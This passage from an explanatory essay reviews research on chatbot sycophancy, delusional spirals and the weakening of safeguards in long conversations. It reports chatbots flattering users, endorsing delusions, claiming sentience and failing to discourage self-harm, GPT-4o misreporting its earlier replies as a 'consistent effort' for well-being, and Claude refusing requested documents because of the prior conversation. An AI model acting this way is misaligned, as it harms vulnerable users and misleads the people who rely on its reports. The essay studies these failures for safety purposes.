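The second remedy is to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how often it is, so she estimates π during the conversation. If the bot seems to agree with whatever she says, she learns to discount it. The warning made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy. They stayed above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from 0.6 upwards, because a very sycophantic bot is easier to detect.

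Even with both remedies together, spirals were significantly more common than at baseline whenever π was 0.2 or more. The warned user did worse with the truthful bot than with the one that invented stories. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

But "significantly more common" can still mean rare. Someone who reasons perfectly and has an accurate picture of how the bot works can't often become 99 per cent sure of something false. If π is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, as the warned user assumes, her average chance of ever becoming that sure of something false is at most 1 in 99. The large effects in the model come from the unwarned user, who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial.

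Even a good warning label probably wouldn't solve most of the problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks and Eugene Torres both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and carried on anyway. They also review experiments in which some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

The model shows that a modest bias can be enough, not that it was enough in any real case. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, although they say the overall pattern doesn't depend on those choices. The simulated user can't ask a friend, read a newspaper or close the app, so she is easier to mislead than most people. But she is less vulnerable than some real users in other ways, because she is never lonely, manic or in love with the bot. She also doesn't have a delusion in the psychiatric sense, because enough contrary evidence would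 change her mind. In this respect she resembles Brooks, who did change his mind, more than someone who would keep the belief whatever the evidence.

### What the chat logs contain

If a slight bias is enough in theory, was the bias slight in the conversations that went wrong? Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some had answered a survey about psychological harm from chatbots. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, and Brooks helped the researchers find participants. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

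The team read the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. A Gemini model then applied the codes to every message.

By this count, chatbots were sycophantic in most of their messages, though the paper gives the share as more than 80 per cent in one place and more than 70 per cent in another. The category is broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good therapists do too. A narrower category is more informative. The chatbots credited the user or the user's ideas with grand significance in 37.5 per cent of their messages. They claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent.

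These rates are probably too high. In 280 random checks, Gemini applied a code 49 times, while a majority of human raters applied it 25 times. But even if the true rate of grand significance were half the reported rate, it would still appear in nearly one message in five.

The researchers also found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, adjusting for how far along the conversation already was. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also predicted longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and draw out more of these messages.

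Most of these people's conversations were short, with a median of 14 messages, although the longest ran to 5,067. A delusion can apparently last for months across hundreds of separate chats.

Steven Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcript, which found more than 85 per cent unwavering agreement, supports the same conclusion. That figure doesn't measure π, because an impartial reply sometimes agrees with the user too, but the chatbot Brooks talked to for three weeks was clearly far more than slightly biased.

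Neither study has a comparison group. Moore and colleagues dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion, so we can't tell how much more sycophantic the chatbots were in these conversations than they are with the millions of people who use them without trouble. Chatbots might flatter everyone this much, though only a few people come to harm, or they might be mildly agreeable in most conversations and extremely agreeable in a few.

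### How the two sides feed each other

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. Much the same team labelled each message in the logs of 19 people by whether it endorsed a delusion, then modelled how each endorsement changed the odds that later messages would also endorse one.

In their model, a delusional message gives later messages a push that fades with each turn. Pushes can add up if a new one arrives before the last has faded. Mehta and colleagues estimated the push along four routes:

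| Route | Strength of one push (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user says something delusional, the chatbot is very likely to go along with it, but this effect disappears almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier endorsements have a weaker effect that lasts much longer. Their effect also accumulates, because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for the users. On average, the accumulated effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

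Even a small tendency to agree may be enough for a chatbot to endorse a strange idea once, and its own words then make the next endorsement more likely. This could explain how a bias as mild as the one in Chandra and colleagues' model produces the extreme agreement in the transcripts. It would also explain why Gemini and Claude went along with Brooks's theory when reporters gave them excerpts that already contained ChatGPT's enthusiastic replies.

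Mehta and colleagues also found that their full model fitted the data far better than a version in which chatbots echo users without influencing them. But they acknowledge that better prediction doesn't prove causation. If someone is becoming manic, both sides of the conversation may become stranger over the same few hours even if the chatbot didn't cause the mania.

Another problem is that human raters disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional. When a label is wrong, the chatbot's reply may still indicate what the user believed, so it could help predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on them. An experiment could settle whether replies have an effect, but trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

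### What clinicians doubt

Some psychiatrists and psychologists think the harm comes from this interaction between user and chatbot. Sebastian Dohnány and others, whose work Mehta and colleagues build on, call it a technological folie à deux, after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In the classic pattern, a vulnerable person forms a false belief and someone close keeps reinforcing it. Neither would necessarily have developed the delusion alone.

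The main alternative explanation is that the person would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Delusions have long featured technology. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later supplied the content of many delusions without necessarily causing them. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with what the person has just said, which makes a larger effect plausible but doesn't prove it.

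Clinicians also distinguish between having a strange belief and being ill, since many people hold odd beliefs and live well. Doctors become concerned when someone can't stop thinking about the belief, is completely convinced of it, or suffers because of it. Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may do most of their damage by turning a passing idea into a preoccupation. This fits the stress-vulnerability account of psychosis, in which an existing vulnerability and an outside stress combine to produce illness.

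Clinicians also have reason to dislike the term "AI psychosis", because psychosis usually involves more than false beliefs and can include hallucinations, disorganised speech and trouble functioning. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. Even that may overstate cases like Brooks's, since the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

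In clinical experience, flatly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so a model that simply told users they were wrong might score well on a test and still fail to help them. Mehta and colleagues' study of chat logs can't show whether correcting a delusion helps, because they modelled only the effect of endorsing one.

Under the interactional view, companies still bear some responsibility, because they can change how their chatbots respond even though they can't control their users' mental health. If harm requires both a vulnerable person and an agreeable chatbot, making the chatbot less agreeable should prevent some of it, even if the person's vulnerability is the larger cause.

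### How often it happens in ordinary use

The best figures on real conversations come from Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 per cent of them, about 1 in 1,300, they found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048 per cent, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief.

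Those percentages are small, but at the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at how the distortion happened in about 7,200 moderate and severe cases. Most often, Claude validated something the user already believed. Less often, it made unjustifiably precise claims about things nobody could know, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. Users typically asked for validation, built on what they got, and seldom tested their ideas against reality. The distortion grew in most of these conversations. This pattern is close to the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, and it supports their warning that stopping a model from inventing facts won't be enough.

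The figures have some weaknesses. Claude rated its own conversations, though its ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a belief that grew across many chats. About 40 per cent of the conversations were about software development, where users rarely express delusions such as having a cosmic mission.

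More importantly, the study gives a rate for all conversations, not just those with people who are losing touch with reality. Suppose all the severe failures happened in conversations with such people. If those made up one conversation in 500, a severe rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean that Claude failed in nearly 40 per cent of them. If they made up one in 50, the failure rate would be about 4 per cent. The published figures fit either possibility, so they can't show whether the underlying bias is large or small.

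### How much the models differ

Tests with simulated users avoid this problem. The best known is Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech. It consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. Another AI model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or wild ideas. GPT-5 then grades each reply for behaviours such as pushback, sycophancy, escalation and delusion reinforcement.

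The Decoder reports that in early results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. One of the top scorers was also the grader, which may have biased the scores.

Tim Hua tested eleven models in 12-turn conversations, and Deepseek-v3 came out worst. He also used AI to play the users and grade the replies, but his characters were different. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in Hua's test. He concluded that Claude was susceptible to the seeker but not to the characters he had invented. A single score for how prone a model is to encouraging delusions may therefore hide important differences, since a model can resist an obviously ill user and still go along with a curious, excited one.

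Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether such tests reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Nearly all automated tests use the developers' interface, because researchers can run thousands of conversations through it cheaply. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the Spiral-Bench openings with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the developers' interface and the ordinary chat app, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the chat app, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the answers back. Two people and GPT-5 graded every reply.

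GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developers' interface as in the app, where it also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. OpenAI says that the versions it offers developers are the ones used in ChatGPT. If so, the software and instructions around a model can nearly halve its harmful behaviour without any change to its weights. If the versions differ, many published tests have measured versions that ordinary users never use.

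In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per reply. A chat version of GPT-5, tested through the developers' interface, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August 2025. By October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio.

The two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. The main findings held whichever grader the researchers used, so the AI grader is probably not the study's biggest weakness.

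The simulated user is a bigger problem. In one conversation, the character played by Kimi K2 agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, apparently typing to ChatGPT the whole time. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. It is fair to criticize GPT-5 for that, but the conversation also shows how little the character resembled a real person in crisis.

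The tests ran for 20 turns, or 40 messages, which is longer than most conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs. But the tests lack the history behind those conversations. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they couldn't test whether memory makes things worse.

*DelusionEval* (2026) draws on real episodes in which users came to harm, not on invented characters. It reports that larger or newer models don't consistently do better, which is evidence against the idea that models are simply too weak to recognise a delusion.

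### What severe harm is evidence of

Severe harm to a user is therefore weak evidence of a deep flaw in the model. An agreeable chatbot can lead a careful reasoner to near-certainty in a falsehood without any drive to make people psychotic or any aim beyond the next reply. Its own earlier replies can also make it more agreeable as the conversation continues.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, since they never argued from how many people were harmed or how badly. A slight bias that is harmless in ordinary chats but seriously harmful in unusual ones also fits what they mean by a brittle proxy. But the loop offers a plainer explanation of why a model that can describe the right behaviour fails to show it. The model may only have to lean slightly towards the user's view at each step, without ever facing an obvious choice between helping and harming.

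The differences between models are harder for them to account for. Some models scored almost four times as high as others on Spiral-Bench, which suggests, as Hua's results do, that a company's choices about what to reward and how to configure the product matter a great deal. Plaintiffs can also cite the safer models as examples of a safer design.

But the same tests weaken any simple claim that a model's disposition is good or bad. Claude 4 Sonnet's ranking changed when the simulated user changed, and GPT-4o behaved differently depending on how researchers accessed it. A model might have a real and fairly stable tendency to agree with an excited amateur theorist, but not show it with other users or in other kinds of work.

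Chandra and colleagues' model is partly encouraging for those who think training aimed at the wrong thing. Cutting sycophancy (π) fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, reduces the chance of a spiral in an unlimited conversation about tenfold, from 31 to about 3 per cent. But rewarding accuracy won't be enough if the chatbot can still choose which accurate things to mention.

The feedback loop supports the product view most, because a company can interrupt the loop without removing the bias that started it. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. A company could also send a summary of the user's claims to a fresh copy of the model, whose answer wouldn't be influenced by the earlier praise. Brooks did something similar when he took his theory to Gemini.

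## Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

A trained preference for agreement would affect a model's replies from the first message, so it doesn't fully explain why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. The model may have lost track of something it needed, such as an instruction from the company or the user's mention of an illness, which would be a capability failure. Or it may still have all the information, but the conversation has changed how it tends to use it. OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long conversations fits both explanations.

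### Getting lost in ordinary tasks

Models also get worse at harmless work when a user spreads the instructions over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the facts one message at a time.

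Fifteen models scored 39 per cent lower on average when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original score, so splitting the task had lost very little information. When the pieces came separately, the models' best attempts got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

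In a smaller test of two models, the problem appeared in conversations of just two messages, which are far too short for a model to have run out of memory. Laban and Hayashi think that models answer too soon, fill the gaps with guesses, and then rely on their own wrong answers. A final message that restated everything raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway to the 93.0 it scored when it had the whole task from the start. The wrong answers were still in the conversation, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

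Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute this failure to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of capability. These tasks don't test safety, but under either explanation they show that a conversation can make a model behave worse even while everything the user said is still in its context.

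A company can't solve this by wiping the history after every message, because history usually improves the answers. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compares answers to the last message of ordinary chats, generated with and without the earlier messages. Including the earlier messages raised the average score from 3.31 to 3.80 out of 4.

### Safety training on short exchanges

According to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), safety training and testing often grade a model's reply to a single crisis message. A model trained this way could learn to offer a crisis line when someone mentions suicide in a new chat, but learn little about what to do when a user says the same thing after confiding in it for a month. The safeguard would then never have covered long conversations, rather than weakening as they grew.

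If safeguards weaken because models are trained on short conversations, training on longer ones should help, and it does. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes such training for small models that handle both images and text. On an independent benchmark, their safety index rose from 0.50 to 0.81, and harmful requests succeeded less often at every conversation length tested. But this training might also teach a model to resist the other pressures that build up in a long conversation, so its success doesn't prove that training on short conversations caused the weakness.

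### Early instructions losing influence

When a model writes a word, its attention mechanism determines how much each earlier piece of text influences that word. The shares of attention add up to one, so new text competes with old. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-word system prompt would get 10 per cent of it once the text reached 5,000 words, and 0.5 per cent at 100,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives this law, in which the prompt's share is inversely proportional to the length of the text. It also reports an experiment that supports fading attention as a cause of drift from instructions.

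Real models don't spread their attention evenly. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked the system prompt's share of attention in a small Llama 2 model. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly, the share would have declined smoothly. The model drifted from its instructions over the same period, but the researchers described this only as a co-occurrence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* also warns that attention shares don't reliably show how much information gets through.

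Sometimes a model loses access to earlier parts of a conversation. GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or somewhat under 100,000 words. A conversation of more than a million words, like Allan Brooks's, would exceed that limit many times over. If a user mentions a bipolar diagnosis in a message that later drops out of the window, the model can't take it into account unless a memory feature has saved it.

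Fading or lost text is a good explanation for why a model might neglect a user's early disclosures or a rule in the system prompt, but a poor one for why it would lose protective behaviour learned in training. That behaviour is built into the weights, so it doesn't depend on a passage at the top of the conversation.

### Imitating earlier replies

Language models are very good at continuing patterns, including patterns in their own replies. After fifty replies that treat a user's delusion as real, the most natural next reply also treats it as real. This would explain Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's endorsements of a delusion have a lasting influence on its later messages.

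Researchers can test whether a model's own replies hurt its later performance by removing them from the conversation and leaving the rest. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several models this way on 48 reasoning tasks each. In 34 cases a model solved the task only without its earlier replies, and in 5 cases only with them. Mistral-7B, a small model, tended to act at the last turn as if it still needed more information when it could see its earlier replies, but answered when they were removed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise reports that removing a model's replies recovers some of the performance it loses in long mathematical conversations.

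A model can also persist with a position it helped to develop. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), researchers asked five models to write either an email about rehiring a man called Alex or an announcement closing the role for good. With no conversation history, the models wrote all 130 requested documents. After Claude had helped to build up a history against bringing Alex back, it wrote the rehiring email in only 2 of 15 runs. It was just as unlikely to write the closing announcement after a history that favoured reconsidering him. Claude was evidently following the direction of the conversation rather than a fixed opinion about Alex. Kimi and GLM resisted one decision more than the other, so they seem to have combined this persistence with a preference of their own.

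In these cases, the conversation history made the models less likely to do what the user asked, so sycophancy can't explain everything that goes wrong in long conversations.

Safeguards probably don't weaken only because chatbots imitate their own earlier replies. *DelusionEval* replayed real conversations and found that adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. The researchers then adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had already shown the behaviour being measured. Each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about the same amount. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or on active help with harm.

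But the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, so they contained more of the user's distress and strange beliefs. The adjustment shows that simple copying of one behaviour isn't the full explanation, but it doesn't show that length alone is harmful.

### Drift from the assistant character

Pretraining lets a language model write as almost any character, and later training teaches it to write as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research fellows, examined whether long conversations move a model away from that character.

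Researchers had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for ordinary assistant answers. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, called the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

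Next, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three models, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They had no system prompt, so the drift cannot have come from a system prompt losing its influence.

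Where a reply falls on the axis also seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on gradual wear. That message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A therapy-like conversation may produce more drift because people disclose more as it continues.

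Distance from the assistant character correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to the next question, and replies close to that character were very rarely harmful. But leaving the character doesn't automatically make a model dangerous. A model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the models in place with a method they call activation capping. As the model writes, the software checks its position on the axis and, if the value is below a set minimum, raises it to that minimum. On prompts designed to draw models into harmful roles, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

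They also replayed a conversation in which a simulated user came to believe he was awakening an AI and mentioned that his family was worried. Without capping, the model Qwen's reply included "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". With capping, its reply was hedged and nudged him towards healthier behaviour.

This is good evidence against forgetting, because capping adds nothing to the text the model reads. If Qwen had lost the information about the worried family, or its general knowledge of how to treat a vulnerable person, changing its position on the axis couldn't have restored it. The information must have been available all along, and only the model's response to it changed. But Lu and colleagues replayed only a few such conversations and couldn't test the larger commercial models that most people use. Capping may also simply make a model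 more cautious about everything.

"Disposition" may not be the right word for what Qwen had when it drifted, since a disposition is supposed to be stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never properly defined the assistant, so models fill in this fictional character from whatever they have read. On that view, drift shows that a model's good disposition is weak more than it exposes a hidden bad one. Lu and colleagues come close to this view when they write that training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

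### The same message to a fresh copy

Measuring a decline in safety doesn't show what caused it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds that strong safety on the first turn doesn't guarantee safety later, but states that it doesn't isolate a mechanism or show that length alone is responsible. To find the cause, researchers need experiments in which forgetting and a changed disposition would produce different results.

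The simplest experiment is to send the same message to a model with a long history and to a fresh copy with none. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) created a 116-turn conversation for *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. One of them played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and an early GPT-5 model increasingly encouraged him. They gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it, followed by one of 12 worrying messages. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

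GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history, scoring 1.65. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by contrast, intervened more strongly as the history grew. They often used the relationship built up in the conversation to help the man, and took responsibility for earlier replies that had misled him.

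GPT-4o's scores alone don't show whether the original lost information or its disposition changed, because a fresh copy should do better in either case. But the whole history was only about 30,000 tokens, which easily fits in GPT-4o's context window, and the researchers used no custom system prompt.

After 116 turns, GPT-4o still gave specific safety advice, but it did so while treating the man's delusion as true. When he suggested stopping his psychiatric medication, it recommended talking to the prescriber. Yet it also accepted the idea that the drugs dulled his perception of the simulation, and proposed that he record what he perceived without them.

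In a study by Nicholls and colleagues, the same long conversation made some models worse and others better, so length doesn't inevitably weaken safeguards. The contrast between models was large, although the study collected only one reply for most combinations and had the models continue a conversation that another model had written.

Sterna and colleagues found similar differences when they sent fifteen models the same 30-message script, in which a stressed and isolated user slowly becomes psychotic. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised a possible mental health problem by the fifth message and held that view consistently from the tenth. Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help on the third day and never again, even as the user got worse. This is a clear example of erosion, though it comes from a single conversation with each model.

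By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant, by contrast, was consistently identifying the crisis, but it never advised the user to take a break from talking to it. Clinicians could disagree about whether it should have, since an isolated person may have nobody else to talk to. If it should have, it failed in how it responded to the crisis, not in recognizing it.

### Harmless and emotional conversations

Lu and colleagues' comparison of coding with therapy suggests that safeguards weaken less in a long conversation about spreadsheets than in one about despair. If length caused forgetting, they should weaken equally in both. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of child safety, also found that answers got worse over repeated questions mainly on sensitive subjects, such as family, self-harm and sex, while answers to harmless questions were generally stable.

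*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared distressed users who had delusions with distressed users who didn't. When distress was mild, the delusion made models more likely to intervene. But once the user was at risk of harm, it made the smaller open models less likely to intervene, perhaps because they had been going along with the delusion for too long. GPT-5.5 and Claude did much better.

These results favour a change in disposition as the explanation, but a model also has fewer chances to fail when the questions are harmless. A better test would give the model the same message from a suicidal user after three hours of programming help and after three hours of confessions. If it responded equally badly in both cases, length would be the more likely cause.

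### Asking the model to judge itself

At the end of the full conversation, Nicholls and colleagues also told the models that they were being tested and asked them to assess their own conduct in light of documented cases of AI-related delusions. GPT-4o defended the replies, which a different model had written, claiming a "consistent effort" to promote mental well-being.

This could mean that GPT-4o was unable to detect the problem, or that whatever had distorted its earlier replies also distorted its assessment, since the whole delusional conversation was still in its context. A fresh copy of the model, given the transcript as someone else's conversation, would provide a fairer assessment.

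### Restating the rule

The most direct way to test whether a model has forgotten a safeguard is to remind it late in the conversation. The lapse looks like a defect of memory if the safeguard comes back, and like a disposition if the model carries on as before. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced drift in ordinary tasks, and that drift levelled off even without them.

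The most detailed test is *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in which four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD talking to a friend in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The models tended to drift out of character. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the drift by 22 to 27 per cent, and repeating the full description of the student slowed it by 35 to 38 per cent. Having a second model check which symptoms had faded or become exaggerated and write specific corrections slowed it by 87 per cent, but no method stopped it completely.

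Each reminder disappeared from the text after a single reply, so at most 5 of a model's 14 replies in a conversation were written with one present. The results therefore don't show that most of the drift survives a reminder. The advantage of the specific corrections is more informative. The full description already covered how the models should behave, so they seem to have drifted more from failing to detect departures from it than from losing track of what it said. Leins and colleagues say they haven't yet worked out which part of the correction made the difference.

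Playing a student is also very different from protecting a suicidal user. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, tests safety more directly by comparing regular reminders, a single safety framing and no intervention over 12 turns. The pilot included only nine conversations for each approach, too few to settle the question.

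Even a clear result could be interpreted in more than one way. A reminder can push the model towards safe behaviour without restoring anything it had lost, just as an employee who cuts corners may stop when the manager walks past, even though he never forgot the rules. A reminder about suicidal users might also fail because the model hasn't recognised that the user is suicidal, rather than because it has a settled tendency to do harm.

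### Why forgetting would still matter

The evidence from these experiments suggests that simple forgetting isn't why the models' safeguards weakened. GPT-4o's replies became much riskier even though the whole conversation was still in its context window, and capping improved Qwen's replies without giving it any new information. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation in conversations that run for weeks, because early messages drop out of the window.

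Someone who sees the harms as product defects could accept either explanation. Nicholls and colleagues saw two models resist the same conversation, and they call the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure". Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a model whose behavior depends so heavily on the preceding text has only a superficial version of the values its developers wanted.

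That answer would have some force even if forgetting explained everything. A decent person knows she shouldn't encourage a friend's suicide, even if she hasn't read a rule about it recently. If a model needs the rule in recent text, its good behaviour depends on somebody having foreseen the situation, written the rule and kept it there. The same would be true of an agent that fills its context window with its own work overnight.

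If forgetting is the cause, a company's position would also be harder to defend, because reminders are easy to add. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that waiting for signs of drift worked better than sending reminders on a fixed schedule, so a company could send them without having to detect when a conversation goes wrong.

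## Whether fixes last and whether the tendency carries over to other behaviour

If ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions was an ordinary defect, OpenAI should be able to fix it with little effect on the model's other behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to get the problem mostly under control, but they think the underlying tendency will survive and cause trouble in some other form. A successful fix is therefore consistent with both views. Later models might provide evidence to distinguish them, as might experiments on whether one bad behaviour leads to others.

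### GPT-5 and flattery

OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt, then changed the training for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company graded replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the grade as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5, which OpenAI announced at the launch as a drop from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent. A version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 0.040.

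A model rewarded for low sycophancy scores will usually get them, so this result is weak evidence about flattery that the grader doesn't detect. OpenAI also sampled replies to real users in early trials, and found sycophancy 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. That is better evidence, although OpenAI again decided what counted as sycophancy.

Kirgis and colleagues also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o in their independent tests. But they counted almost one instance of sycophancy per GPT-5 reply, so the "under 6 per cent" figure depends heavily on how you distinguish sycophancy from politeness.

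Commercial pressure then worked against the fix. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that OpenAI announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after saying it would retire its older models. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases like "good question" and "great start", though The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Many ChatGPT users wanted the old model back, whereas customers don't usually want the old part back after a safety recall. Whether this kind of fix lasts depends on the model and on how much business the company is willing to lose.

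### A separate repair for delusions

Reducing flattery didn't solve the problem of delusions. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5's rate of poor replies in mental health emergencies was over 25 per cent lower than GPT-4o's, a much smaller improvement than it claimed for sycophancy. An early GPT-5 model also wrote the increasingly delusional replies in Nicholls and colleagues' 116-turn conversation.

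On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to improve its replies to distressed users. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated replies, and OpenAI trained the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in difficult conversations where users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3 per cent for the August version to 92.6 per cent for the October version.

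OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measures of the same update:

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August to October version | Fall in poor replies to real users | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
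| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 97% | about 80% | 42% |

These measures don't agree very well. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of poor replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of almost 90 per cent. Clinicians saw a reduction of only 39 per cent, even though they compared the October model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians rated different conversations from those in the automated test, and agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, but the automated test still seems to have given more favourable results.

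Some of the jump from 27 to 92 per cent could have come from how OpenAI built the tests. It chose cases where its existing models were falling short, which makes a new model look good. Suppose two models are equally safe, each giving a bad reply to 10 per cent of messages, and their failures are unrelated. If a company tests the second model on the messages the first got wrong, the second will get about 90 per cent right.

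At least some of the improvement was probably real, though. Kirgis and colleagues also saw a large improvement between August and October, and they hadn't chosen their conversations by looking for the August model's failures. GPT-5.2 later resisted the long delusional conversation in Nicholls and colleagues' study, so the fix seems to have lasted through at least one change of model.

The figures for real users are harder to interpret because OpenAI published reductions without the rates themselves. A 65 per cent reduction could take the rate of poor replies from 30 to about 10 per cent, or from 3 to about 1 per cent. OpenAI did estimate that about 0.07 per cent of users in a given week, or 700 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such rare events are hard to detect and that its estimates could change materially.

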